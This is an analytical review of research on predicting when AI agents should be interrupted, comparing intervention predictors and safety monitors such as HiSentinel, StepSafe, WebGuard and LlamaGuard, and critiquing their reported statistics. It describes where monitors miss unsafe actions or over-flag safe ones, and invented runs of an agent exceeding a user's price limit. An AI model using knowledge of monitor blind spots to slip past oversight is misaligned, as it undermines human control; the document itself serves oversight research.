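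The paper's main result is a 61.4–63.4% improvement in prediction accuracy. These are percentage-point gains in step accuracy, which rose from 23.9% to 85.3% for Gemma and from 18.3% to 81.7% for LLaVA. Never flagging anything would score 85.3%, which equals Gemma's accuracy and exceeds LLaVA's. Gemma's eight hits were offset by eight false alarms, so its improvement would have been just as large if it had learned never to flag anything.

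One would expect a model with an implicit threshold of 0.5 to predict interventions this rarely. Guo and colleagues do not report how a lower threshold would change fine-tuned Gemma's recall and false alarms.

### Ranking the predictors

The three scoring methods rank these predictors differently. The weighted-error columns below sum the errors over the test set, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 3, 6 or 9. An unusable answer counts as no alarm.

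| Model | PTS | Youden's J | Cost, miss = 3 | Cost, miss = 6 | Cost, miss = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.303 | 0.18 | 95 | 182 | 269 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 0.201 | 0.17 | 96 | 183 | 270 |
| GPT-4o | 0.147 | 0.05 | 123 | 210 | 297 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.293 | 0.07 | 130 | 205 | 280 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two examples and reasoning | 0.243 | 0.22 | 122 | 170 | 218 |
| Gemma, untrained | 0.187 | 0.05 | 196 | 205 | 214 |
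| Never ask | 0.000 | 0 | 111 | 222 | 333 |
| Always ask | 0.151 | 0 | 214 | 214 | 214 |

By PTS, fine-tuned Gemma comes first and Claude a close second. By Youden's J, Gemini is first and Claude is not far above zero.

Fine-tuned Gemma does best in the cost columns when a miss is between one and about five times as bad as a false alarm. Beyond that, Gemini does better because its 13 fewer misses outweigh its 66 additional false alarms (66/13 is about 5.1). Once a miss is more than nine times as bad, asking at every step is better than using any of these predictors.

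Many of the tasks in CowCorpus were searches for information, where a mistake may waste no more than a page load. For those, a low ratio seems reasonable and fine-tuned Gemma looks like the best choice. Mistakes can be more serious when an agent can place orders or delete files. If a needless question wastes a minute and an unnoticed mistake would waste an hour, none of the predictors is good enough to replace asking at every step, assuming that the user keeps reading the questions.

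Gemini's lead over Gemma on Youden's J may well be due to chance. With 37 interventions in the test set, each one caught or missed changes recall by 2.7 percentage points. The lead is 0.04, but its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is about 0.11 even if the steps are independent. Gemini's result is also the best of four prompt settings on the same test data, which favours it. The comparison with GPT-4o is more reliable, because GPT-4o caught as many interventions as fine-tuned Gemma but raised 28 more false alarms on the same 214 routine steps.

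It is also unclear which model would be better if both flagged steps equally often. If fine-tuned Gemma also flagged a random 32% of the steps it currently leaves unflagged, it would have 74 false alarms, the same as Gemini, and catch about 17 interventions, compared with Gemini's 21. Choosing the extra flags by Gemma's own probabilities should work better than random choice, so Gemma might match Gemini.

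All three commercial models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones on these test steps. Newer models are much better at finding missing information in HiL-Bench, the test in which agents must ask questions to complete deliberately underspecified tasks. They would probably also recognise more of the loops and overlooked price limits in CowCorpus, but greater capability would not help them predict interventions caused by a preference that appears nowhere in the input.

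### Examples, reasoning and inputs

Guo and colleagues also varied what the commercial models received. Each cell below gives the interventions caught, followed by the false alarms.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with reasoning | Two examples | Two examples, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 / 55 | 10 / 49 | 6 / 32 | 7 / 40 |
| GPT-4o | 8 / 36 | not reported | 10 / 58 | not reported |
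| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 / 59 | 15 / 56 | 19 / 86 | 21 / 74 |

Adding worked examples to the prompt changed how often the models predicted an intervention more than how accurately they timed those predictions. Without reasoning, Claude caught half as many interventions when given two examples, and its F1 for intervention steps fell from 0.231 to 0.160. Its step accuracy still rose from 68.1% to 74.9% because it also raised 23 fewer false alarms. The same examples led GPT-4o and Gemini to predict interventions more often, which lowered their accuracy by 8 and 9.5 percentage points, respectively. Youden's J fell for all three models.

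The Perfect Timing Score can be misleading. With two examples, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.147 to 0.206, although only 10 of its 68 flags were correct. Random flags would achieve the same precision, 14.7%.

Reasoning before answering slightly raised accuracy and lowered F1 when the prompt contained no examples. Claude's PTS fell from 0.293 to 0.164. Guo and colleagues suggest that people often step in on intuition, and that having to justify its answer makes a model flag interventions too late. There is little evidence for this. Claude caught only two fewer interventions with reasoning, and Gemini one fewer. With two examples in the prompt, reasoning helped both models catch more. PTS also can't show that a flag came late, because its formula treats a late flag the same as no flag.

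For Claude with two examples and no reasoning, they also compared different views of the web page:

| Input | Interventions caught | False alarms | Step accuracy | F1, intervention steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree only | 10 | 49 | 69.7% | 0.208 |
| Screenshot only | 7 | 38 | 72.9% | 0.171 |
| Both | 6 | 32 | 74.9% | 0.160 |

Combining the two inputs raised Claude's accuracy only because Claude flagged less often, and it caught fewer interventions each time. Guo and colleagues conclude from the higher accuracy that the combination helps. But at most 22% of flags were correct in any of the commercial models' settings, and when so few are correct, removing flags even at random nearly always raises accuracy.

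Showing Claude the user's earlier actions in the run raised its step accuracy from 76.3% to 81.4%, but this gain also seems to come only from fewer false alarms. The paper gives a second score for each version, 0.433 without the actions and 0.449 with them. Both match the macro F1 of a model that catches no interventions, which equals accuracy / (1 + accuracy), so Claude seems to have caught none in either version. The two accuracies also match 45 and 48 correct answers out of 59, so the whole difference may be three steps.

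### Stalled progress

A recent robot study suggests that predictors may do better by looking at progress over several steps than by judging the proposed action alone. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They then compared two simple rules for predicting when a person would take over. One rule flags a step when the robot's action is clearly worse than the best available action. The other flags a step when

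V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

Here V(sₜ) estimates how close the robot is to success at step t, and δ is a threshold. The rule predicts a takeover when the robot has made too little progress over the last k steps or has moved further from success. The researchers tried many values of k and δ and kept the pair with the highest F1.

On held-out test data, the progress rule caught 61% of intervention steps with a precision of 18%. The bad-action rule caught 45% with a precision of 11%, and random flags had a precision of 8%. From these figures, Youden's J is about 0.34 for the progress rule and 0.13 for the bad-action rule. Actions just before a takeover looked about as good as actions at other times, so the current action alone is little help in predicting one.

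The progress rule needs an estimate of how close the robot is to success. Teegavarapu and colleagues obtained one by first training another robot controller to do each task well, but web agents seldom come with such an estimate. Another limitation is that the participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the study partly measures how well they followed instructions. Still, the result fits what participants in CowCorpus said about breaking the agent out of loops. The number of steps since the agent last reached a new state might be a useful input for a web predictor.

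### A model for each group of users

People differ in how readily they step in, so Guo and colleagues also trained separate predictors for the takeover, hands-on and collaborative groups. They continued training LLaVA on each group's runs at a reduced learning rate, which changes the model in smaller steps. They then tested each model on all three groups.

For the hands-on and collaborative groups, the model trained on the group's own runs had the highest PTS. For the takeover group, the model trained on the hands-on group's runs scored highest. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data, since the takeover group has only 11 interventions and the hands-on group has 37. They suggest that users who rarely step in could benefit from a model trained on people who often do, because frequent interventions show more clearly where the agent goes wrong.

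The test is too small to establish this, though it is plausible. If about a sixth of each group's steps went into testing, as in the corpus overall, the takeover result depends on roughly two interventions and the hands-on result on six. One intervention more or less could change which model comes first. The test also compares the three specialised models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them beats the general model they started from.

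Someone who has just installed the agent has no history from which to assign a group. Guo and colleagues used the groups from their original study when they later tried the predictor with returning users. For new users, a developer would have to start with the general model or ask them how closely they want to supervise.

### When the label describes the action

Training raised recall much more clearly in a project that didn't try to copy users. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites by their consequences:

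- Safe actions have only trivial effects that one can undo immediately, such as using a search bar or typing a review without submitting it.
- Low-risk actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart or logging out.
- High-risk actions have significant or irreversible effects, or affect other people. Examples include posting a review, sending an email and deleting an account.

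Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each website looking for actions that change something. If an action's effect was unclear, they could carry it out and then revise the label. Three reviewers then checked the labels against the definitions. About 22% of the actions are high-risk.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on 1,982 of these actions. The best was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that sees a screenshot with a box around the element the agent wants to use. Averaged over all the test actions, its recall for high-risk actions rose from 20% to 76%, and the share of actions it put in the right one of the three classes rose from 37% to 80%. The results depended on how unfamiliar the websites were:

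| Test actions | Number | Accuracy, before → after | High-risk recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other actions on websites from the training set | 495 | 39% → 87% | 20% → 83% |
| New websites in familiar domains | 650 | 43% → 88% | 21% → 90% |
| New websites with little traffic | 143 | 27% → 85% | 14% → 86% |
| Social and entertainment websites, domains absent from training | 1,669 | 38% → 75% | 22% → 67% |

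The fine-tuned model's recall of 67% on unfamiliar domains is unimpressive by itself, because GPT-4o-mini reached 66% on the same actions without fine-tuning, in one of its two input formats. But GPT-4o-mini classified only 46% of the actions correctly, compared with 75% for the fine-tuned model, and recognised 21% of the low-risk ones.

Zheng and colleagues do not report how often each model wrongly labelled an action high-risk, so their table is not enough to calculate Youden's J. The fine-tuned model recognised at least 87% of low-risk actions in every test, so it labelled at most 13% of them high-risk. Unlike Gemma on CowCorpus, it improved greatly on both kinds of error.

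Some of its remaining errors would interrupt people needlessly. Guardrail models often labelled filling in a field halfway through a passport application as high-risk, although nothing happens until the user submits the form. They did the same for clicking a "Checkout" button that only opened the next page. As on CowCorpus, reasoning tended to make models less likely to raise an alarm. On most of the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate overall but caught a smaller share of high-risk actions when it reasoned first.

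An action's risk level may be easier to predict than when a user will step in. The risk label follows a written definition, which the model receives as part of its input, and doesn't depend on who is watching. Sending an email is high-risk for any user, while two users may react differently to the same toothpaste. The evidence is also usually on the screen, for instance in the text of a button. The WebGuard predictor receives neither the user's instruction nor the history of the run, and apparently doesn't need them.

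The risk labels are probably cleaner too. A reviewer can correct a wrong one by looking at the page again, whereas the record of a user who did nothing doesn't show whether the user approved or wasn't looking. Such corrections can matter a lot. Saunders and colleagues reduced deaths by a factor of 20 with 20 minutes of them. The training set is also larger. It contains about 440 high-risk actions if they are as common there as in the whole dataset, compared with roughly 160 interventions in CowCorpus's training data. Because the two projects differ in all these ways, we can't tell from their results which difference matters most.

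Researchers can also collect risk labels in larger numbers, because they don't need to watch a user at work. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) has 9,203 records for training and testing a model that decides whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. About half are synthetic, and the rest come from five existing benchmarks. The records don't show when a particular person would want to be asked.

In the shoe search from the first section, opening the $140 pair is a safe action by WebGuard's definitions, so a perfect risk predictor would not flag it. It would flag the final order, even if the agent had found exactly the right shoes. Many users would welcome being asked to confirm the order, but the request would come long after the mistake about the price.

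High recall on one set of risk labels may not carry over to another. *OSGuard* (2026) tests monitors on actions by agents that operate a computer. DeAction, a guardrail from a different benchmark project, rarely flagged actions as unsafe and caught only 21% of the unsafe ones, with a precision of 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model following written instructions, caught 48% with a precision of 77%. In WebGuard, by contrast, small specialised models beat larger general ones, but the specialised models had trained on data from the same project.

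Other ready-made monitors either miss most unsafe runs or flag most safe ones. *HINTBench* (2026) tested five of them on agents' runs with risks that arise without an attacker. Three, including LlamaGuard3-8B, recognised 91% to 100% of the safe runs but at most 10.5% of the unsafe ones. The other two, both versions of AgentDoG, recognised 91% to 96% of the unsafe runs but only 7% to 14% of the safe ones. AgentDoG would therefore raise an alarm on almost every run, a problem that its high recall alone would not reveal.

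## Can a predictor learn from what happened after each step?

A researcher who trains a predictor on recorded runs knows whether a doubtful command did any damage and whether the agent noticed. A predictor in use has to make its prediction before any of that happens. HiSentinel, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in September 2026 in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, uses the later part of each run during training but not when it is in use.

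HiSentinel is a small language model, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, that checks each of a coding agent's actions before the action runs. It can allow the action, redirect the agent with a written correction, or pause the run so the agent can ask a person. In one task, an agent had to stop Sphinx, a documentation generator, from warning about missing pages that extensions would create later, while keeping the warnings about pages that really were missing. The agent proposed an edit containing a branch that did nothing, so Sphinx would still have reached the old warning. HiSentinel blocked the edit and asked for a correction based on the surrounding code. The agent then moved its check ahead of the warning, and the run passed all the tests. Without HiSentinel, the same agent failed the task.

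### Labels written in hindsight

Zhao and colleagues trained HiSentinel on SWE-Intervene, a dataset of 6,923 decision points, which are the moments just before a coding agent carries out a proposed action. About two thirds come from two collections of agents' runs, Open-SWE-Traces and SWE-Hero. The rest come from SWE-chat, the developer sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected.

GPT-5.5 could see the rest of the run when it labelled each point "allow", "redirect" or "pause". Its guidelines were to judge whether intervening would help the agent complete the task. Human reviewers then rejected 25.3% of the interventions it proposed. Because they concentrated on proposed interventions, the reviewers could remove doubtful ones but were unlikely to find any that GPT-5.5 had missed.

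If the 1,682 interventions that passed the review are all the interventions in the dataset, they make up 24% of the decision points. That share is far higher than it would be in everyday use, because Zhao and colleagues chose points where the decision mattered, such as the step where an error began to spread.

Coding agents rarely stop to ask questions, so examples of "pause" were scarce. To find more, Zhao and colleagues searched SWE-chat for moments when the agent had asked its user a question. They kept only cases in which the agent needed the answer to proceed, and removed the question and answer from the input.

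These examples come from real work, but they include only the gaps that the agent noticed. When an agent guesses at a missing requirement instead of asking, the log contains no question, and a separate predictor would be most useful in those cases. About 69% of SWE-chat comes from Claude Code, so the examples may also largely reflect when Claude Code asks questions.

Each label is also based on a single recorded continuation. GPT-5.5 could read what followed the action but had to infer what would have followed an intervention. Even the recorded outcome might have been different if the agent had continued from the same point again. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) took 62 failed runs by agents doing simulated back-office work for an online shop. They restored each run to a random step, repeated the agent's own action and let the agent continue. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time,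 even though they had chosen runs that failed consistently. A label based on one failed run may therefore attribute the failure to an action that often turns out fine.

### A teacher with the outcome, a student without it

A model that can recognise a mistake in hindsight may not recognise it in time. Canale and Soulis let models replace one action in a failing run, then measured how much more often the agent succeeded than when it repeated its original action. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it could read the whole run and knew the run had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it followed the same runs live. When following live, it tended to step in early and tell the agent to read something, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

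HiSentinel's training addresses this problem through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's probabilities as well as from the labels. It works as follows:

1. The teacher, a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, receives the decision point together with what happened afterwards. It estimates the probability that an intervention is needed. Its own parameters stay fixed.
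2. The student, which becomes HiSentinel, receives only the task, the history and the proposed action. It gives a probability for each of "allow", "redirect" and "pause".
3. Training moves the student's three probabilities towards the label. It also moves the student's combined probability of "redirect" and "pause" towards the teacher's probability of an intervention.
4. A gate applies the teacher's part only where hindsight helps.

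In outline, the loss that training minimises at each decision point is

L = L_label + λ · g · L_teacher

L_label is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the correct label. It is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.3 if it is 10%. L_teacher measures how far the student's probability of an intervention is from the teacher's. The gate, g, is zero where hindsight doesn't help. The weight λ rises during the first 20 training steps and never exceeds 0.25, so the labels count for more than the teacher.

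The teacher's probabilities contain information that a label lacks. The label "redirect" may describe both a disastrous edit and a borderline one, but the teacher can give "redirect" a probability of 95% for the first and 55% for the second. Training also softens these probabilities by halving their log-odds, which turns 90% into 75%.

The gate is useful because hindsight can mislead. For instance, a run may succeed despite a bad action, and a teacher given that outcome may underrate the danger. Removing the gate lowered F1 for interventions (with "redirect" and "pause" counted as one class) from 79.0 to 77.4.

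Merging "redirect" and "pause" for the teacher mattered more. When the teacher had to distinguish all three classes, intervention F1 fell to 74.4, barely above the 73.3 the student reached with no teacher. One likely reason is that a failed run shows that an action went wrong but gives less evidence of whether the agent could have fixed it alone. The teacher also had no examples of natural pauses. Zhao and colleagues used those only for the student's labels, because what happens after a question depends on the user's answer.

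Training for the written corrections was separate and left the part that decides when to intervene unchanged. The model first learned from 1,345 example messages, then from 800 pairs of a better and a worse message. In the final version, 76.8% of messages were supported by the run and 73.5% gave the agent something it could act on. Training the decisions and the messages together lowered these shares to 66.9% and 63.2%.

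### Recognition and task results

The 1.7-billion-parameter model had an intervention F1 of 79. If 24% of the test points were interventions, flagging every point would score only about 39. The model was much better at recognising pauses, with an F1 of 92.9, than redirects, with 66.3, perhaps because missing information is easier to notice than a flawed edit. The pause score could also be inflated if removing the agent's question left recognisable traces in the input.

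Zhao and colleagues then ran HiSentinel alongside three coding agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks, each a real issue in an open-source project. In Ask or Assume, the agent receives an incomplete task description, and a simulated user with the full description answers its questions.

| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified Mini: alone → with HiSentinel | Ask or Assume: alone → with HiSentinel |
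|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% → 44% | 23% → 33% |
| Devstral | 20% → 30% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% → 66% | 58% → 61% |

Qwen3-Coder solved seven more of the 50 tasks (22, up from 15), Devstral five more and Claude three more. Results from so few tasks vary by chance even when nothing changes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the full 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and a 50-task test is about three times as noisy. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks switched between pass and fail when the same model tried them again. At that rate, about six of 50 tasks would switch, and the total would typically change by two or three.

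Claude's gain of three tasks could therefore easily be chance. Qwen3-Coder's result is stronger. With HiSentinel, it solved eight tasks that it had failed alone and failed only one that it had solved alone. If each of these nine changes were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. All six comparisons in the table also show an improvement, which would happen one time in 64 if each were a coin toss. HiSentinel probably helps these agents, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

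Part of the gain on Ask or Assume comes simply from questioning the simulated user, which the other monitoring methods that Zhao and colleagues tested could also do but rarely did. With Claude, HiSentinel increased the average number of tokens per run by 58% on SWE-bench Verified Mini and by 74% on Ask or Assume.

### Misses and false alarms in coding runs

To find out whether hindsight contributed to these gains, Zhao and colleagues trained one version without a teacher and another whose teacher did not know the outcome. They tested both with Qwen3-Coder.

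| Version | Intervention F1 | Tasks solved, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 73.3 | 17 (34%) |
| Teacher without the outcome | 75.1 | 18 (36%) |
| Teacher with the outcome | 79.0 | 22 (44%) |

The versions without hindsight raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the necessary interventions. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence for their view, described in the first section, that misses matter more than false alarms for coding agents.

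The experiment only partly supports this. The full version also has the highest F1, so it may have solved more tasks because its judgments were better overall, regardless of which of the two errors does more harm. Running the same model at several thresholds would distinguish between these explanations.

The difference of four or five tasks is also small, and part of the apparent benefit of hindsight could be noise. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reused stored calculations from earlier steps to save computing time. This should not change a model's decisions, but small numerical differences altered 13 of 896 matched decisions. The number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18, about the same drop as without hindsight.

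An audit of HiSentinel's interventions gives more direct evidence that false alarms did little harm. HiSentinel intervened 242 times during the 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder. Zhao and colleagues rated 109 of these interventions as helpful, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful, using only what was known before each one. Although 133 interventions were neutral or harmful, the agent failed only one task that it had solved without HiSentinel. But the 109 helpful interventions rescued only eight tasks, so the agent may also have ignored some good advice, or failed later for other reasons.

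Fewer than half of the interventions were helpful, even though the model did well on the labelled data. One likely cause is the lower base rate in complete runs.

Other monitors have done much more harm. In the same test, a method called SWE-PRM intervened 284 times, and three of those interventions helped. It rescued one task and lost six. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model trained to predict whether a run will fail. Every training step was labelled with the final outcome of its run, a much cruder use of hindsight than HiSentinel's. The model separated failing from successful runs very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, but when it intervened on a question-answering benchmark, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell by about 26 percentage points. Two other agents lost little or nothing in their best settings.

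Vasudev and colleagues explain such results with a simple formula:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r is the share of those that intervening rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that intervening spoils. Intervening helps when p is greater than d/(r + d). The audited runs with Qwen3-Coder, which failed 70% of the tasks alone, give these values:

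| Monitor | Rescued (r) | Spoiled (d) | Failure rate above which it helps | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | 8/35 = 23% | 1/15 = 7% | 23% | +14 points |
| SWE-PRM | 1/35 = 3% | 6/15 = 40% | 93% | −10 points |

By this formula, the same predictor can help a weak agent and harm a strong one. If HiSentinel's rates stayed the same with an agent that solves 90% of its tasks alone, the agent's success rate would fall by about 4 points. But a stronger agent might be better at ignoring bad advice, and the estimate of d depends on a single lost task.

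The content of the message probably matters too. Vasudev and colleagues' predictor either undid the last action or warned the agent that it was likely to fail, without explaining what was wrong. HiSentinel's corrections are more specific, so an agent can compare them with the code. In Canale and Soulis's experiment, live supervisors replaced an action in 1 to 8 of 25 runs that were going to succeed, and this had almost no effect on the outcome. Most of these replacements were refunds or emails much like the agent's own, and the agent still completed the task.

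### When the alarm goes to a person

If all 242 of HiSentinel's interventions had gone to a developer and produced the same results, the developer would have answered about five questions per task, or 35 for each additional task solved. At one minute per question, each additional task would have taken 35 minutes of the developer's time. Needing ten minutes to get back to other work after each question would have added almost six hours, and most developers would rather fix the failed task themselves.

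This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a developer would probably give better corrections than a small model and so rescue more tasks. HiSentinel also sends many of its corrections straight to the agent and limits the number of interventions per run.

Redirects and pauses should have different thresholds because a false alarm wastes more time when it goes to a person. By the rule from the third section, if a needless redirect wastes ten seconds and a missed error wastes ten minutes, the system should redirect whenever the probability of an error is above 1.6%. If the flag goes to a person and a false alarm wastes one minute, the threshold is 9%.

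False alarms can also cause later misses when a person is in charge. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study of a coding assistant that offered help without being asked, one participant compared unwanted offers to advertising.

Agents can ask people fewer questions and still perform nearly as well. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited customer-service agents to between one and three optional questions per task, using simulated users. The agents kept 86–94% of the task reward they had earned with unlimited questions. The burden on users fell by 36–73%, on a measure that includes the number of questions, how hard they are to read and whether they were avoidable. Whether the lost reward is acceptable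 depends on the task. A user exchanging clothes might gladly accept a slightly worse result in return for fewer questions, but a developer changing a production database probably would not.

### Running the alternatives

Some researchers test what an intervention would do by restoring the agent's environment to the same point several times and trying a different option each time. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibration Is Not Control*, using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The options were to let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert program, or quit.

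They then trained the same simple predictor on different labels and measured its regret, the average difference in value between the best option and the one it chose. Regret was 0.513 when the labels recorded only whether the agent would fail, and 0.094 when they recorded the value of handing over.

Failure labels did so badly because many failing runs could not be rescued. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best option 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time, and the risk score could not distinguish the two cases. A predictor that asks a person for help whenever failure looks likely would similarly waste that person's time on runs that can't be rescued.

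The advantage persisted when the helper was GPT-5.4 instead of an expert program. On 300 new tasks, a predictor trained on the results of the alternatives handed over 35% of the time, with a success rate of 45%. One based on the risk of failure handed over more often, 48% of the time, but had a success rate of only 37%. The improvement was small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer and try again.

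SWE-Intervene's labels fall between these two kinds. They are GPT-5.5's judgments of whether an intervention would help, which is closer to the right question than whether the run failed, but nobody carried out the interventions to check those judgments.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) included asking the user as an option. At 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools, they ran every permitted option among asking the user, searching, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the 3,115 recorded outcomes to predict success, the cost of the interaction and the risk of a serious error. Using the model in complete runs raised the benchmark's overall score by up to 0.0575.

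Each outcome in Liu and colleagues' data shows what happens when the agent continues alone after one intervention. In use, the model may intervene repeatedly, which creates situations that the data do not cover. They therefore return control to the agent once the model has chosen the same option three times in a row. They tried five rules for limiting interventions, and only this one still helped when they reweighted the results by task type.

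To run the alternatives, researchers must be able to restore the environment exactly, which is often possible for a folder of code but rarely for a live shopping site. They also need an answer to every question the agent might have asked. A recorded run only contains answers to questions the agent did ask, so researchers have to simulate the other answers. Simulated users can be more helpful than real ones, as they were in Zhou's planning tasks. Labels produced with an overly helpful simulated user would overstate the value of asking.

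## Can reinforcement learning improve both sides of the trade-off?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. A developer can therefore score questions that come too early, questions that come in time and missed problems differently. Gu and colleagues used this approach to train StepSafe, the monitor that outputs "continue", "ask" or "stop" before each of an agent's actions. Its two versions have 4 and 8 billion parameters and start from the open Qwen3 models.

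StepSafe is meant to prevent harm, while the models trained on CowCorpus predict whether a user will step in. When an agent opens the page for a $140 pair of shoes, the right answer for StepSafe is "continue", even if the user would have paused the agent. StepSafe's input includes the task and an access policy, but not what a particular user tends to object to.

A harm monitor can take a user's preferences into account if its training data include them. *SAFETY SENTRY* pairs some of its examples with a short profile of the user, who may want to confirm every irreversible change or may have approved certain routine ones in advance. In a test where adding the profile always changed the right answer, the trained model was right 88.4% of the time without the profile and 87.0% with it. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. But these profiles state the relevant preference outright,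 which users of a shopping agent seldom do. *InquireMobile* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the agent itself, in this case a phone agent, to ask its user for help or clarification.

### Three landmarks and a reward

To produce labels, GPT-5.6 Luna read each unsafe run from beginning to end and marked three of the agent's actions:

- The first visible sign of risk is the earliest action that gives concrete evidence of the later violation. A risky request from the user is not enough by itself.
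- The rule-breaking step is the action that violates the policy if it runs.
- The last preventable step is the action that would do the irreversible harm. The monitor judges each action before it runs, so it can still prevent the harm at this step.

They always come in this order, but two or all three can fall on the same step.

In an invented run, a user lets the agent buy running shoes for up to $100. The agent opens the shop (step 1), searches for shoes (step 2), puts a $140 pair in the basket (step 3) and fills in the address (step 4). At step 5 it places the order, which exceeds the limit but can still be cancelled. It opens the order page at step 6. At step 7 it requests immediate dispatch, after which the shop accepts no cancellations.

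| Stage | Steps in the shoe run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of risk, or anywhere in a safe run | 1–2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the first sign until the rule-breaking step | 3–4 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Rule-breaking step, if harm is still preventable later | 5 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the rule-breaking and last preventable steps | 6 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last preventable step | 7 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

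At steps 3 and 4, asking scores higher than stopping because the user might be happy to pay $140. From step 5 on, stopping scores highest. Training replays a recorded run only until the monitor intervenes. A monitor that continues at steps 1 to 3 and asks at step 4 therefore receives +1, +1, −1 and +1. A monitor that asks at step 2 receives +1 and −1. A monitor that never intervenes receives +1 twice and −1 five times.

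It is debatable whether a question at step 7 should score as badly as letting the dispatch go ahead, because asking also pauses the agent. The penalty makes sense if there might be nobody to answer.

Gu and colleagues compared these stage-dependent rewards with a simpler scheme that scores only whether the monitor was right to intervene, treating "ask" and "stop" alike. Youden's J was almost the same, at 0.412 with the stage-dependent rewards and 0.410 without them. The main difference was that the monitor issued a "stop" in 71.7% of unsafe runs with them and 62.9% without. The stage-dependent rewards therefore seem to affect how and when the monitor intervenes more than how well it tells safe runs from unsafe ones.

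### Comparing answers at the same step

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If each attempt gets a single score, that score applies to all its decisions, right or wrong. In the shoe run, an attempt that misses the order would also be penalised for its correct decisions at steps 1 and 2.

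Gu and colleagues instead have the monitor attempt each recorded run eight times, and compare each answer only with the other answers given at the same step:

advantage = the answer's score − the average score of the other answers at that step

Suppose all eight attempts reach step 3, and at that step five continue, two ask and one stops. The advantage is 1.5 for asking, 0.93 for stopping and −0.79 for continuing. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, regardless of what the monitor does later in the run.

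They also give routine steps and intervention steps equal total weight. About 85% of the annotated steps call for "continue", so a plain average would give routine steps 85% of the influence on training. With equal totals, an intervention step counts on average about 5.7 times as much as a routine one. Reweighting like this has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, so it should reduce misses and add false alarms.

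Gu and colleagues started from the untrained 4B model and changed only how training assigns credit. With one score per attempt, the monitor missed 31.5% of unsafe runs and left 73.4% of safe runs alone. With same-step comparison and equal weights, it missed 26.4% and left 70.1% alone. Youden's J rose only from 0.40 to 0.41, so the monitor mostly traded more false alarms for fewer misses. None of the experiments changes the weights alone, so it is unclear how much of this shift comes from the weights.

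### Learning restraint from false alarms

Same-step comparison provides no signal when all the attempts agree, because every advantage is then zero. Gu and colleagues sampled eight answers from the supervised model at each of 4,111 training steps. The eight decisions about whether to intervene were all right at 54.8% of the steps and all wrong at 5.0%. Same-step comparison cannot directly correct the errors in that 5.0%.

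They therefore added a form of distillation in which the monitor is its own teacher. As with HiSentinel, the teacher sees information that the monitor won't have in use. Training then favours the words in the monitor's answer that this information makes more likely. On intervention steps, the teacher sees the correct answer and a description of the violation. Safe steps contain no violation to describe, so the explanation has to come from somewhere else, and Gu and colleagues take it from the monitor's own false alarms:

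1. The training program logs each false alarm, with the kind of violation the monitor claimed and the kind of action it was judging.
2. Once a group of similar alarms has at least three cases from at least two runs, the model writes a rule for when such an alarm is unfounded.
3. The same model applies the rule to up to three of the logged false alarms and up to five known violations of the same kind, including the most similar one. The program keeps the rule only if it clears at least half of the false alarms and none of the violations. If the rule clears a violation, the model may rewrite it once with that violation as a counterexample.
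4. On later safe steps, the teacher sees up to two of the rules that fit the monitor's claim.

For example, a monitor might keep flagging an agent for reading personal data for a report it is allowed to produce. The model could write a rule allowing the agent to read such data when the policy permits the report. The program would reject this rule if the rule also cleared a run in which the agent sent the report to someone outside the company.

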